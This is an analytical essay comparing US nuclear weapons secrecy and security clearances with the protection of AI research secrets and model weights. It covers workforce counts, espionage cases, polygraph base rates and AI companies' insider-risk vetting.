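# Keeping Research Secret: Small Cleared Nuclear Weapons Programs and the Large Commercial AI Workforce

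## The comparison and what it claims

Since 1942 the United States has tried to keep the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons inside a cleared community, a group of people the government has investigated and authorized to see secret information. By contrast, competing companies and universities in many countries do most of the research on artificial intelligence (AI), and they publish much of what they find. The part they hold back has become valuable, and several writers have proposed guarding it the way governments guard nuclear secrets.

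Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) that AI secrets would soon rank with the country's most important defense secrets, and complained that companies were protecting them no better than ordinary business software. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, proposes studying how the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, controlled its information. Others doubt that the project's methods would transfer to AI. Its bomb laboratory, Los Alamos, was a fenced town under close surveillance. The policy researcher Dean Ball remarks in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers offered such conditions today would go to work at a startup instead.

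### How the United States organized nuclear weapons work

Until the summer of 1942, American work on a bomb was mostly university research. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, appointed program chiefs, and scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley worked under them. Bush then brought in the Army Corps of Engineers. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he did so because the Corps knew how to build factories and because the need for security favored putting the work under the military. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13 and put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge of the whole project on September 17. From then on, the scientists who had dominated the effort played a supporting part in a very large construction project.

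The Army controlled people as well as buildings. According to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the Army vetted workers, fenced the sites, censored communications, and compartmentalized the work so that each person learned only what the job required.

Most of the people who built the bomb worked for contractors, not the government. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947), the civilian agency that succeeded the Manhattan District, reported to Congress that when it took over, the district had a little over 5,000 military and civilian employees of its own, while its contractors had more than 50,000 on the same work. Tennessee Eastman and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals each ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric ran the plutonium plants in Washington State, and the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. According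 to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont, which Groves had courted to build and operate a plutonium plant, insisted on a fee of one dollar and on leaving all patents to the government.

So a physicist at Los Alamos and a machine operator at Oak Ridge worked for different employers, neither of them the Army. But the government owned the principal sites and decided who could work on them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept this arrangement and moved it under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act required the FBI to investigate personnel and created a legal category called Restricted Data. This category covers information on nuclear weapons design, nuclear material production and related matters, no matter who produces the information. The Commission took over on January 1, 1947, and kept the Army's security measures in full force while it reviewed them.

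The agency in charge has changed several times since. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) traces responsibility from the Commission through the Energy Research and Development Administration and the Department of Energy to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which Congress created in 2000. That agency oversees eight sites, all operated by contractors. GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the agency's federal staff at about 1,800 and the contractor employees they oversee at more than 55,000, a ratio of about thirty contractor employees to one federal employee.

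### How AI research is organized

No comparable authority oversees AI research. The most capable general-purpose models come from a fairly small group of frontier AI companies, which compete for customers and staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025 and universities produced one; most of the rest were joint work. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The United States accounted for 50 of the models and China for 30. No US agency routinely investigates the research staff of these companies.

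Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024. Among those with a known affiliation, universities produced 68 percent and companies under 12 percent. This literature is open to anyone and is still growing.

Frontier AI developers have moved the other way, toward secrecy. In 2020, by Stanford HAI's count, developers were about as likely to publish the training code for a notable model as to withhold it. In 2025 they withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open source for four. The most common way to release a model was through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Several of the largest developers no longer disclose how big their models are or how long they trained them. They treat what they withhold as trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner takes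 reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Many AI researchers work only from the open literature and have no secrets to leak. The comparison therefore concerns only holders, the people who know, or can copy, enough of a secret to disclose it usefully.

### Four kinds of secret

How much one holder can give away depends on what sort of thing the secret is.

| Kind of secret | In nuclear weapons | In AI | What one person can carry away |
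|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | That an atomic bomb is possible | That a certain approach to training works | All of it, in a sentence |
| Detailed design or method | The form and dimensions of a bomb's parts | An unpublished way of building or training models (an algorithmic secret) | Often all of it, in documents or in memory |
| Practical know-how | How to process plutonium and survive | How to keep a large training run on course | Only that person's own share |
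| Copyable object | Nothing that is itself a weapon | Model weights | All of it, given access to the files |

General ideas are the hardest to keep secret, since they can get out even if no one who knows them leaks them. The bombing of Hiroshima gave away the largest secret of the Manhattan Project because, as Shapin points out, everyone then knew that such a bomb could exist. Similarly, when a company releases a model with a new ability, its rivals learn that the ability is achievable, but not how to achieve it.

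Designs and methods get out only if someone leaks or steals them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project from Britain, spied for the Soviet Union and passed on a lot of information about bomb design. Wellerstein, in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), said the Soviets used it to coordinate their own investigations and check results, not as a finished blueprint.

The AI counterpart can be far more compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, examined the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It found that some of these fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, or are visible on a screen to somebody walking past. They can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models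 needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer that missed a year of improvements would need roughly three times the computing power to get the same result.

Know-how is harder to pass on than facts, because a person can take it to a new workplace but cannot post it on the internet. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and held that nobody can derive the second from the first. Wellerstein used himself as an example when he told D'Agostino that, given plutonium and told which chemistry to apply, he would probably die trying, since he last studied chemistry in high school. Winston Churchill made a related point in November 1945, when he told the House of Commons that the secret for the Americans to keep was their production methods, which nobody could hand over by sending formulas.

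It is unclear how much of AI development is know-how of this kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group techniques and know-how together as "algorithmic insights", and say that some of the critical knowledge is in the heads of researchers and executives. The proportion matters because one message is enough to give a competitor a method that works for anyone who reads it, but if the method needs an experienced team, the competitor has to hire that team.

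Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent of an object that can be copied and used. A country that stole a bomb design still had to find tons of uranium ore and build the plants to process it. Wellerstein contrasts this with a computer virus, where the written code is already the working technology. Model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up an AI model, are much closer to the virus. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers without paying to develop it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The files can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers calls copying them trivial for a person with unrestricted access. As of December 2025, no theft of a company's weights had been publicly confirmed.

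Weights are easier to protect than training methods in one respect, because they sit in one place and a company can lock them up and let very few people near them. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company needs no direct access to the full weights of its best model. Each theft of methods may transfer less than a theft of weights, but researchers need to know the methods to do their work. One company can therefore have a handful of people with access to its weights and hundreds who know its training methods.

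### The argument in four steps

The case against copying nuclear secrecy runs as follows.

1. Nuclear secrets had few holders, whom the state had vetted and who worked for one employer.
2. AI secrets have many holders, whom no state has vetted and who work for many employers.
3. When holders are more numerous and freer, rules are harder to enforce, leaks are likelier, and it is likelier that somebody publishes alone.
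4. So nuclear-style secrecy will not work for AI research.

"One employer" is inaccurate, because the Manhattan District used many contractors. "One controlling state" is accurate, and the argument still holds with that change, but it can no longer claim that private employment by itself defeats secrecy. General Electric and the University of California both ran secret sites for the government under contract. AI research lacks a single authority that can admit or bar people across all the employers.

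With that repair, steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that records and surveys can settle, but they combine several facts. "Few" is doubtful for the nuclear workforce, which numbered over 115,000 by the end of the 1980s, and more plausible for the people who knew how a weapon worked. "Many" is doubtful for the people with access to model weights and much more plausible for those who know the methods. "Whom no state has vetted" is broadly right for AI companies, though *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that most technology companies use commercial background checks. It judges these checks insufficient against spies and other disloyal insiders.

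Step 3 is a different sort of claim because payroll records can't establish it. The part about leaks relies on a model in which each additional person who knows a secret adds some chance of disclosure. The part about lone publication relies on the unilateralist's curse, a theoretical result that when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the action is taken more often than it should be. The part about enforcement assumes that a rule loses force when people can change employers or leave the country. All three are plausible, but each could be true and still make only a small difference in practice.

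Step 3 is also hard to test by comparing the two histories, because they differ in too many ways. AI researchers are freer than nuclear scientists were, more employers compete for them, and their secrets are of a different kind. If AI secrets turn out to leak more, the number of people who know them may not be the main reason. A cleaner test would need a large community under strict control or a small one under little control.

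Moving from "harder" in step 3 to "will not work" in step 4 also requires assuming that secrecy worked for nuclear weapons, which historians dispute. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that access to written information rarely explains why some states obtained the bomb and others failed, and that politics, expense, treaties and sabotage better explain the failures. He thought it reasonable, but hard to prove, that secrecy may add cost and delay and so give diplomacy more time. If AI secrecy only has to delay others by a few years, it has to achieve much less than if it must keep research secret permanently.

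Step 4 also assumes that the facts in step 2 won't change. Companies could reduce the number of people who know a whole method, and governments could vet those who remain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets and think that frontier AI companies could begin on the first three now. The top two, designed against the most capable state adversaries, would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

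## How many people hold the secrets

Whether the nuclear community was small and the AI community is vast depends on whom one counts. There are at least four groups: everyone employed in the work, those who know its purpose, those who hold a usable part of the secret, and those who could disclose all of it.

### Everyone employed

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel report in the Manhattan District's history. At its peak in June 1944, 125,310 people were working on the project. Workers left throughout the war and contractors replaced them, so many more people worked on it in total. Contractors had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, though they may have hired some people more than once.

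Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war. He assumed that contractors replaced about 17 percent of the workforce each month, a rate that comes close to reproducing the known total, and then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945. The figure is approximate because actual turnover differed a lot between sites and months. For the Soviet bomb project, he has seen estimates of about 600,000 people, a similar share of a population of around 170 million.

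These numbers are a serious objection to calling the nuclear community small. It did not become small after the war either. Today's contractor workforce of more than 55,000 is still nearly half the wartime peak.

Most of the wartime employees built or ran factories. Construction employment at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, peaked in early 1944, and the work then shifted to running the plants. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, is barely visible on the employment chart. Wellerstein estimates that it had a couple of thousand people at most.

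For AI, the total depends mainly on how the workforce is defined. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development as of March 2026. It counts people whose jobs require specialized AI skills and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, including both models and applications built on AI.

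Nobody keeps a register of people who develop AI, so Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita inferred the number from job advertisements. Experts labeled about a thousand ads, and the researchers used those labels and a set of rules to train a classifier, which they ran on a database of US job ads from 2010 to early 2026. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of ads that involved AI development by the number of people working in that occupation. For example, about 52 percent of ads for data scientists qualified, so the method counts about half of all data scientists.

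The classifier did well on a test of 108 ads. The weaker step is assuming that the jobs people already have resemble the jobs employers advertise, which nobody has tested directly for AI. An older CSET definition, based on occupation alone, would give nearly 28 million AI workers, more than fifty times as many. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita think such broad definitions mix up people who build AI systems with those who use AI tools in other jobs and those whose tasks AI may change.

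Even the narrower count includes far more people than those who research the most capable models. Data scientists and data engineers are the most common occupations in it, and managers are a large portion. It would include someone who builds a fraud detector for a bank and may never see an unpublished method from OpenAI or Google.

Stanford HAI counts AI authors and inventors using figures from the data company Zeki, which identifies them by their papers, data deposits and new models. In 2025 there were 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, and about 523,000 in total across the 21 countries Stanford HAI lists. Zeki's data exclude China, which publishes more AI research than any other country, so the world total must be considerably higher.

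Zeki's total is close to CSET's 519,000 only by coincidence, since it covers 21 countries and CSET's covers only the United States. Zeki's figure for the United States alone is less than half of CSET's. CSET's count includes engineers who build AI products without publishing, and Zeki's probably does not. Doctoral students with several papers and no job may appear only in Zeki's count. Counting by published output is also a problem for a study of secrecy, because it may miss researchers at companies that have stopped publishing.

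Over three years, 485,000 people worked on the bomb. The 519,000 people who develop AI are all employed at one time, so it is fairer to compare them with the Manhattan Project's workforce at its peak, which was about a quarter as large. Relative to the country, which has grown since then, the two workforces are of similar size. Wellerstein puts the project's peak at about 0.2 percent of the US labor force, and Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita put AI developers at about 0.3 percent of employed workers today.

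Frontier AI companies employ only a small part of the AI workforce. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Palazzolo's organization chart *OpenAI*, last updated in July 2026, still put the number at roughly 4,500.

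On these figures, the two companies together had fewer than 10,000 employees, about a sixth as many as the US nuclear weapons sites. OpenAI may have grown since July, but even if it had 8,000 employees, the comparison would not change much.

AI staff are harder to count at companies with other lines of business. Epoch AI, which keeps a database on AI companies, uses the headcount of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, to represent Google. It warns that this figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for Google DeepMind, and some of Google's AI staff may work outside the division.

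### Knowing the purpose

During the war, the purpose of the Manhattan Project was secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, an article on why people joined, reports that the vast majority of workers, unlike project officials and top scientists, did not know what the project was trying to accomplish. James Forde, who cleaned glass tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, learned what he had been working on from a newspaper headline about the bombing.

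The museum does not give the number of people who knew the aim was to build a bomb. Los Alamos is a rough guide. It had a couple of thousand people at most, and recruiters did not explicitly tell even all of the scientists there that they would be building a bomb. Others who knew worked in Chicago, Hanford and Washington. The total was probably in the low thousands, or no more than a few percent of the peak workforce.

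Some recruits learned the purpose of the work only after they had agreed to come. The chemist Glenn Seaborg recalled telling people that it was more important than the discovery of electricity, and that he would explain it when they arrived. Bill Wilcox, who went to work at Oak Ridge, asked in his job interview what he would be doing, and the interviewer told him only that it was secret.

AI companies have no comparable secret about their purpose. They announce that they are building more capable models, and their job postings reveal a good deal about their particular plans. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, read the leading companies' postings in early March 2026. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device, and from the descriptions they inferred that it would probably be portable, have a camera and run AI models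 on its own chip.

Everyone who works on AI, and much of the public, knows the purpose of the work. Far more people know the purpose of AI work than of nuclear weapons work, but this enormous difference matters less than it seems. In 1944, someone who knew the aim of the Manhattan Project could have revealed that the United States thought an atomic bomb was feasible and was spending heavily to get one, which was valuable intelligence. Competitors would learn nothing new from someone who revealed that OpenAI is trying to build a better model.

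### Holding a usable part

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos knew enough to help another country's program. They numbered fewer than the couple of thousand people on the site, because that count included support staff. But many people with useful knowledge worked elsewhere. The physicist John Wheeler worked at Hanford, and the engineers who ran the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge understood production processes that a foreign government would have needed. If the senior people at all the sites are counted, probably thousands of people held the secrets.

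The closest figure for AI comes from Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which studies how governments could verify compliance with an international ban on such research. Scher thinks the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI development is small, plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies gives thousands, while including every software engineer and everyone employed by AI chip companies gives tens of millions.

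Scher's estimate covers people who could push the field forward, and whom a government might therefore want to monitor, whether or not they know a company's secrets. It includes talented professors who have never worked at a frontier AI company and may have nothing to leak. The lower end of the range is a better guide to how many people hold company secrets, because it covers the people who work at those companies.

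Even the companies' own headcounts overstate how many people hold the secrets. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, at 31 and 28 percent respectively. If the research shares applied to the staff figures above, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI a little over 300.

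Those two numbers are almost certainly too low. Job postings show whom a company wants to hire next, and both companies had sharply increased their sales hiring over the previous year, so researchers probably make up a larger share of current staff than of the postings. Some people outside research can also know many secrets, such as an engineer who keeps a training run going or a chip designer who knows what the next model will need. A reasonable guess is that each company has several hundred to a few thousand people who hold secrets.

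That is about the size of Los Alamos, but Los Alamos was the only laboratory of its kind in the United States during the war, and several AI companies each have a group like this. Together they have at least thousands of people who know secrets, and the total is perhaps tens of thousands if one includes people at less prominent companies and universities who know some unpublished methods. The AI community therefore probably has more such people than the wartime nuclear one did, from a few times as many at the low end to ten or more times as many at the high end. The total reaches hundreds of thousands only if one counts everyone who can understand the open literature.

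Those hundreds of thousands of people still matter because they might be able to use a leaked secret. A leaked description of a training method is useful to anyone with the skills and computers to try it, and the CSET and Stanford HAI figures suggest that a very large number of people have at least some of the skills. In 1945, far fewer people could have understood a description of a plutonium process, and almost none of them had plutonium.

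These staff counts exclude former employees, who remember much of what they learned. Nuclear secrets can stay sensitive for decades, so the number of living people who know them can grow well beyond the current staff. AI methods go out of date much faster. Someone who left an AI company two years ago still knows things that a weaker competitor would want to know, but probably little that would help a leading company.

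### Disclosing the whole

Probably no one on the Manhattan Project could have disclosed all of its secrets. A scientist who understood the whole bomb design would still have known only part of how to produce plutonium on an industrial scale. Some of the senior staff at Los Alamos could have disclosed the whole design, as could anyone with access to a full set of documents.

In AI, the nearest thing to the whole secret is the model weights, and a person can take them without understanding them. A storage administrator might be able to copy a model without knowing how the company trained it, while a researcher may know many of the training methods but have no access to the files. So the people who can take the weights are not simply a subset of the people who know the methods.

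No frontier AI company appears to have published the number of people who can access its model weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states that many people have access because collecting data and training a large model takes immense effort from many teams. The paper recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they do, and having a dedicated team look for permissions to remove.

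The Google DeepMind paper gives a less comfortable picture than Sella Nevo does, but the two are compatible. Nevo was talking about how little access the work requires, while the paper describes what happens when many teams build one model. The difference between them is roughly how far a company could cut the number of people who hold its secrets without stopping its research.

Time limits on access also complicate the count. If a company gives each engineer access for a week at a time, only a few people may be able to copy the weights on a given day, but hundreds may have had the chance over a year. The yearly number matters more for catching a thief.

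The public may never see either number. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies report on the danger from insiders, including contractors with privileged access, but mainly to regulators and in confidence. It recommends confidentiality because a malicious insider could exploit details of a company's defenses. A headcount would reveal much less than a description of those defenses, so a company could probably publish it safely.

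The table sets the four counts side by side. Where no source gives a number, it has a rough estimate or none.

| Who is counted | Nuclear weapons, United States | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed | 125,310 at the peak in June 1944; about 485,000 in total through August 1945 (Wellerstein) | About 519,000 in the United States in March 2026 (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita); about 5,300 at Anthropic (EconoTimes) and 4,500 at OpenAI (Palazzolo) |
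| Those who know the purpose | Officials and top scientists (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History); probably the low thousands | Everyone, including the public |
| Those who hold a usable part | Probably thousands, many of them at Los Alamos | Thousands to tens of thousands (Scher), fewer if one counts only people who know company secrets |
| Those who could disclose the whole | For the bomb design, some of the senior staff at Los Alamos; for the entire project, perhaps nobody | For model weights, "many people" at Google DeepMind (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*); no published number |

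### How many employers they have

The Manhattan Project's contractors all had the same customer. In AI, at least 20 organizations produced notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's tally. They include a nonprofit institute, several universities, and companies in the United States, China and South Korea. Many of these models were well behind the best, so fewer organizations, though still more than one, have secrets worth stealing.

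The number of people who could leak a secret also depends on how many companies know it. Only people with access to Anthropic's systems can leak the weights of an Anthropic model, so the size of OpenAI's workforce doesn't affect that risk. But several companies may discover the same training method. If five companies each keep a method secret, anyone who knows it at any of the five could leak it, and the most careful company gains little from its caution if a careless one does.

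More people can also learn a secret without any leak. Scher cites Barnett's investigation of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Their developers had worked out around half of the innovations using less computing power than eight H100s (high-end AI chips) can supply. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but many universities and small companies could afford them. An outside researcher who finds the same method independently has no obligation to the original company and can publish it.

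However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Only an organization with a great deal of computing power can find out which ones still work at that scale, and this keeps some of the most valuable knowledge inside a few companies.

The number of people who know the secrets could also fall. Frontier AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a much larger share of it within several years. A company might then need far fewer people who know its methods. The AI systems doing the research would also need those methods, and Scher notes that such systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

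## Clearance: deciding whom to trust

The US government decides, one person at a time, who may learn how nuclear weapons work. Each person it approves gets a security clearance, which is official permission to receive secrets of a certain grade. The government can later withdraw it. The clearance for the most sensitive weapons work is called Q, after the Personnel Security Questionnaire that applicants used to fill out.

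### How a person gets a Q clearance

1. An employer, usually one of the contractors that run the weapons sites, asks the Department of Energy to clear someone whose job requires it. People can't apply on their own.
2. The applicant fills out a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, arrests, drug use and debts. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime.
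3. The applicant gives fingerprints, which the FBI compares with its criminal records.
4. Investigators collect police, court, credit and employment records. They interview the applicant, then neighbors, colleagues and others who know the applicant.
5. Department officials read the file and decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication.
6. A security officer briefs the new holder on the rules and penalties, and the holder signs a nondisclosure agreement.
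7. The government keeps checking. For decades it reinvestigated Q holders about every five years, and it is now replacing this with automated checks that run continuously.
8. If a concern comes up, the department can suspend the clearance at once. The holder receives a letter giving the reasons and can ask for a hearing and then appeal.

Most of this procedure goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act barred contractors from giving anyone Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty, and the Atomic Energy Commission had decided that access would not endanger national security. In 1952 Congress moved most of the investigations to the Civil Service Commission. The FBI continued to investigate people in the most sensitive positions and any case that raised a question of loyalty.

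The Army's wartime checks were less uniform. Workers filled out a questionnaire and gave fingerprints, and the Army most closely investigated those who would see secret information. But many of the scientists had been working on the bomb before the Army arrived, so it was investigating people who already knew the secrets. Any government that began vetting AI researchers now would have the same problem.

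Officials deciding a clearance case today follow the thirteen guidelines in SEAD-4, which the Director of National Intelligence put into force in 2017. The guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, money, drugs, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Officials are supposed to weigh the whole person, so an old, repaid debt counts for less than a new, hidden one. They must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), where it held that nobody has a right to a clearance.

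People who handle weapons or large amounts of bomb material need more than a Q clearance. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program adds a psychological evaluation, a medical assessment, drug and alcohol tests, and a review by the person's supervisor, all repeated every year. A supervisor who has a concern about someone can take them off the work the same day. The armed forces run a similar program for the troops who guard and maintain their weapons. Both programs screen for illness, drinking and distress as well as disloyalty, because an unstable person with access to a warhead is dangerous even if loyal.

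### Spies who passed

Klaus Fuchs was already spying when he came to the United States in December 1943. He had been a communist in Germany and had fled to Britain, where the security service MI5 had a report of his politics from the 1930s. MI5 gave it little weight because it came from Nazi officials. British officials told Leslie Groves that they had cleared every member of their scientific mission, and Groves accepted this because he did not want to offend an ally. He wrote in his memoir that he doubted the British had investigated Fuchs at all.

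Theodore Hall was eighteen when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944. He had left-wing friends, as many students did. That October, while on leave in New York, he sought out Soviet representatives and offered them what he knew, because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. He had not yet made that decision in 1943, so no investigation that year could have found it.

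George Koval is probably the most embarrassing case. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, studied chemistry in Moscow and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, where his job monitoring radiation took him through much of the site. A careful check of where he had spent the 1930s should have stopped him.

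So a better investigation would probably have caught Koval and might have caught Fuchs, but not Hall. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, is a later case like Hall's. He had worked for the agency for more than twenty years before he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985.

We can't estimate from these cases how often vetting fails. They include only spies who were eventually identified, and nobody knows which rejected applicants would have spied. US codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall by reading Soviet cables, years after both had passed on what they knew.

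### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, had a record that would have disqualified most applicants. His wife, his brother and several friends had been communists. Army security officers objected to him, but in July 1943 Groves overruled them and ordered his clearance, explaining that he was "absolutely essential to the project." The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep the clearance.

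In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges again cited his old associations and added that he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing of about three weeks, a three-member board found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. On June 29, 1954, the Commission agreed, four to one. The majority relied on his associations and on what it called defects of character, including lies he had told security officers during the war, and not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb.

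Most of this evidence was already in Oppenheimer's file in 1943 and 1947, but since then the government had come to need him less and he had opposed more powerful people. One of them was Lewis Strauss, who headed the Commission. In his interview with D'Agostino, Alex Wellerstein described Strauss as the man who took Oppenheimer down.

The decision did very little to protect secrets. Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to expire the next day, the Commission could have stopped consulting him, and he still knew everything he had known before. The decision was more effective as discipline, because it ended his influence on weapons policy and warned other scientists that they could lose their access for giving unwelcome advice, even though the Commission denied that it was punishing advice.

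The Department of Energy vacated the decision in December 2022 and called the process flawed. An AI company or agency that gained similar power over researchers could misuse it in the same way, for example against those who object to how their employer handles safety.

### Polygraphs and the problem of rare spies

In 1999 the Department of Energy began giving polygraph tests to staff at its weapons laboratories, after accusations that a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, had passed secrets to China. Lee later pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling information. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether polygraph tests work.

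In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the Council reviewed 57 studies, most of which tested how well polygraphs detect lies about a specific incident, such as a staged theft. The polygraphs did much better than chance but were far from perfect. Screening employees is harder, because the examiner has no incident to ask about and must use broad questions about espionage or sabotage. Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on them in screening, and warned that people can learn to beat the test.

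Even a much better test would flag mostly innocent people, because spies are rare. If 5 of 10,000 employees are spies, a test that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 4 spies and about 500 innocent employees.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Others | about 500 | about 9,495 | 9,995 |

The test flags about 504 people, and more than 99 percent of them are innocent. An employer who dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 125 honest employees for each spy removed, and would still have one spy.

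This test is still better than nothing. One in 2,000 of all employees was a spy, compared with about one in 9,500 of those who passed. The employer could also give the 504 people who failed a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. About three spies and 25 innocent people would fail both, few enough to investigate properly. In practice, two tests are rarely independent, since a nervous person tends to look nervous on both.

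The Council's own, less favorable illustration assumed ten spies among 10,000 employees and a polygraph more accurate than the Council thought likely in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, they would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. A test set to flag only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the ten spies.

As long as spies are equally common, testing more people doesn't change how many innocent people the test in the table flags per spy, but it does increase the number of cases to investigate. At a company with 500 researchers, the test would flag about 25 people, and a small security team could look into each of them. Among the roughly 519,000 people who develop AI in the United States, it would flag about 26,000.

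### What AI companies can check

AI companies already screen the people they hire. Anthropic tells applicants in a privacy notice that it collects background check information. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risk (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

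Ordinary checks work much better against false identities than against blackmail. An employer can verify a name, a degree and past jobs within a few days, but those records won't show whether somebody will give in to blackmail two years later.

The companies are also hiring counterintelligence staff. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), Ma reports figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and the chip company Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

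Some of the new staff hold clearances even though the researchers they watch don't. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that OpenAI is advertising for a senior security investigator with a US government clearance and at least eight years of experience. In early 2024 the company advertised for an insider risk investigator with three years of experience.

But former intelligence officers lose their government powers when they move to a company. A federal investigator can search government files that companies may not see, and an applicant who lies to one risks prison, while an applicant who lies to a company usually risks only the job. According to Huxiu, security officers recommend looking into candidates' social lives and finances, and even giving them polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States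 from using polygraphs this way, though given what the National Research Council found, the ban probably does little to weaken their screening.

State law also limits how companies can vet candidates. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, which regulates background reports through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer who pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report.

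Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He objects to letting candidates see counterintelligence assessments of themselves. A spy who read one would learn what the company had noticed, and perhaps who had told it.

The Act allows these investigations but forbids hiding them from the candidate. That rule is justified because, in the base-rate example, nearly everyone the test flags is innocent, and an innocent person who never sees the report can't correct a mistake in it. The federal system handles the same conflict by giving people who lose a clearance a hearing and as much of the reasons as secrecy allows. Rejected job applicants get no similar hearing, so without the right to see the report they would have very little protection.

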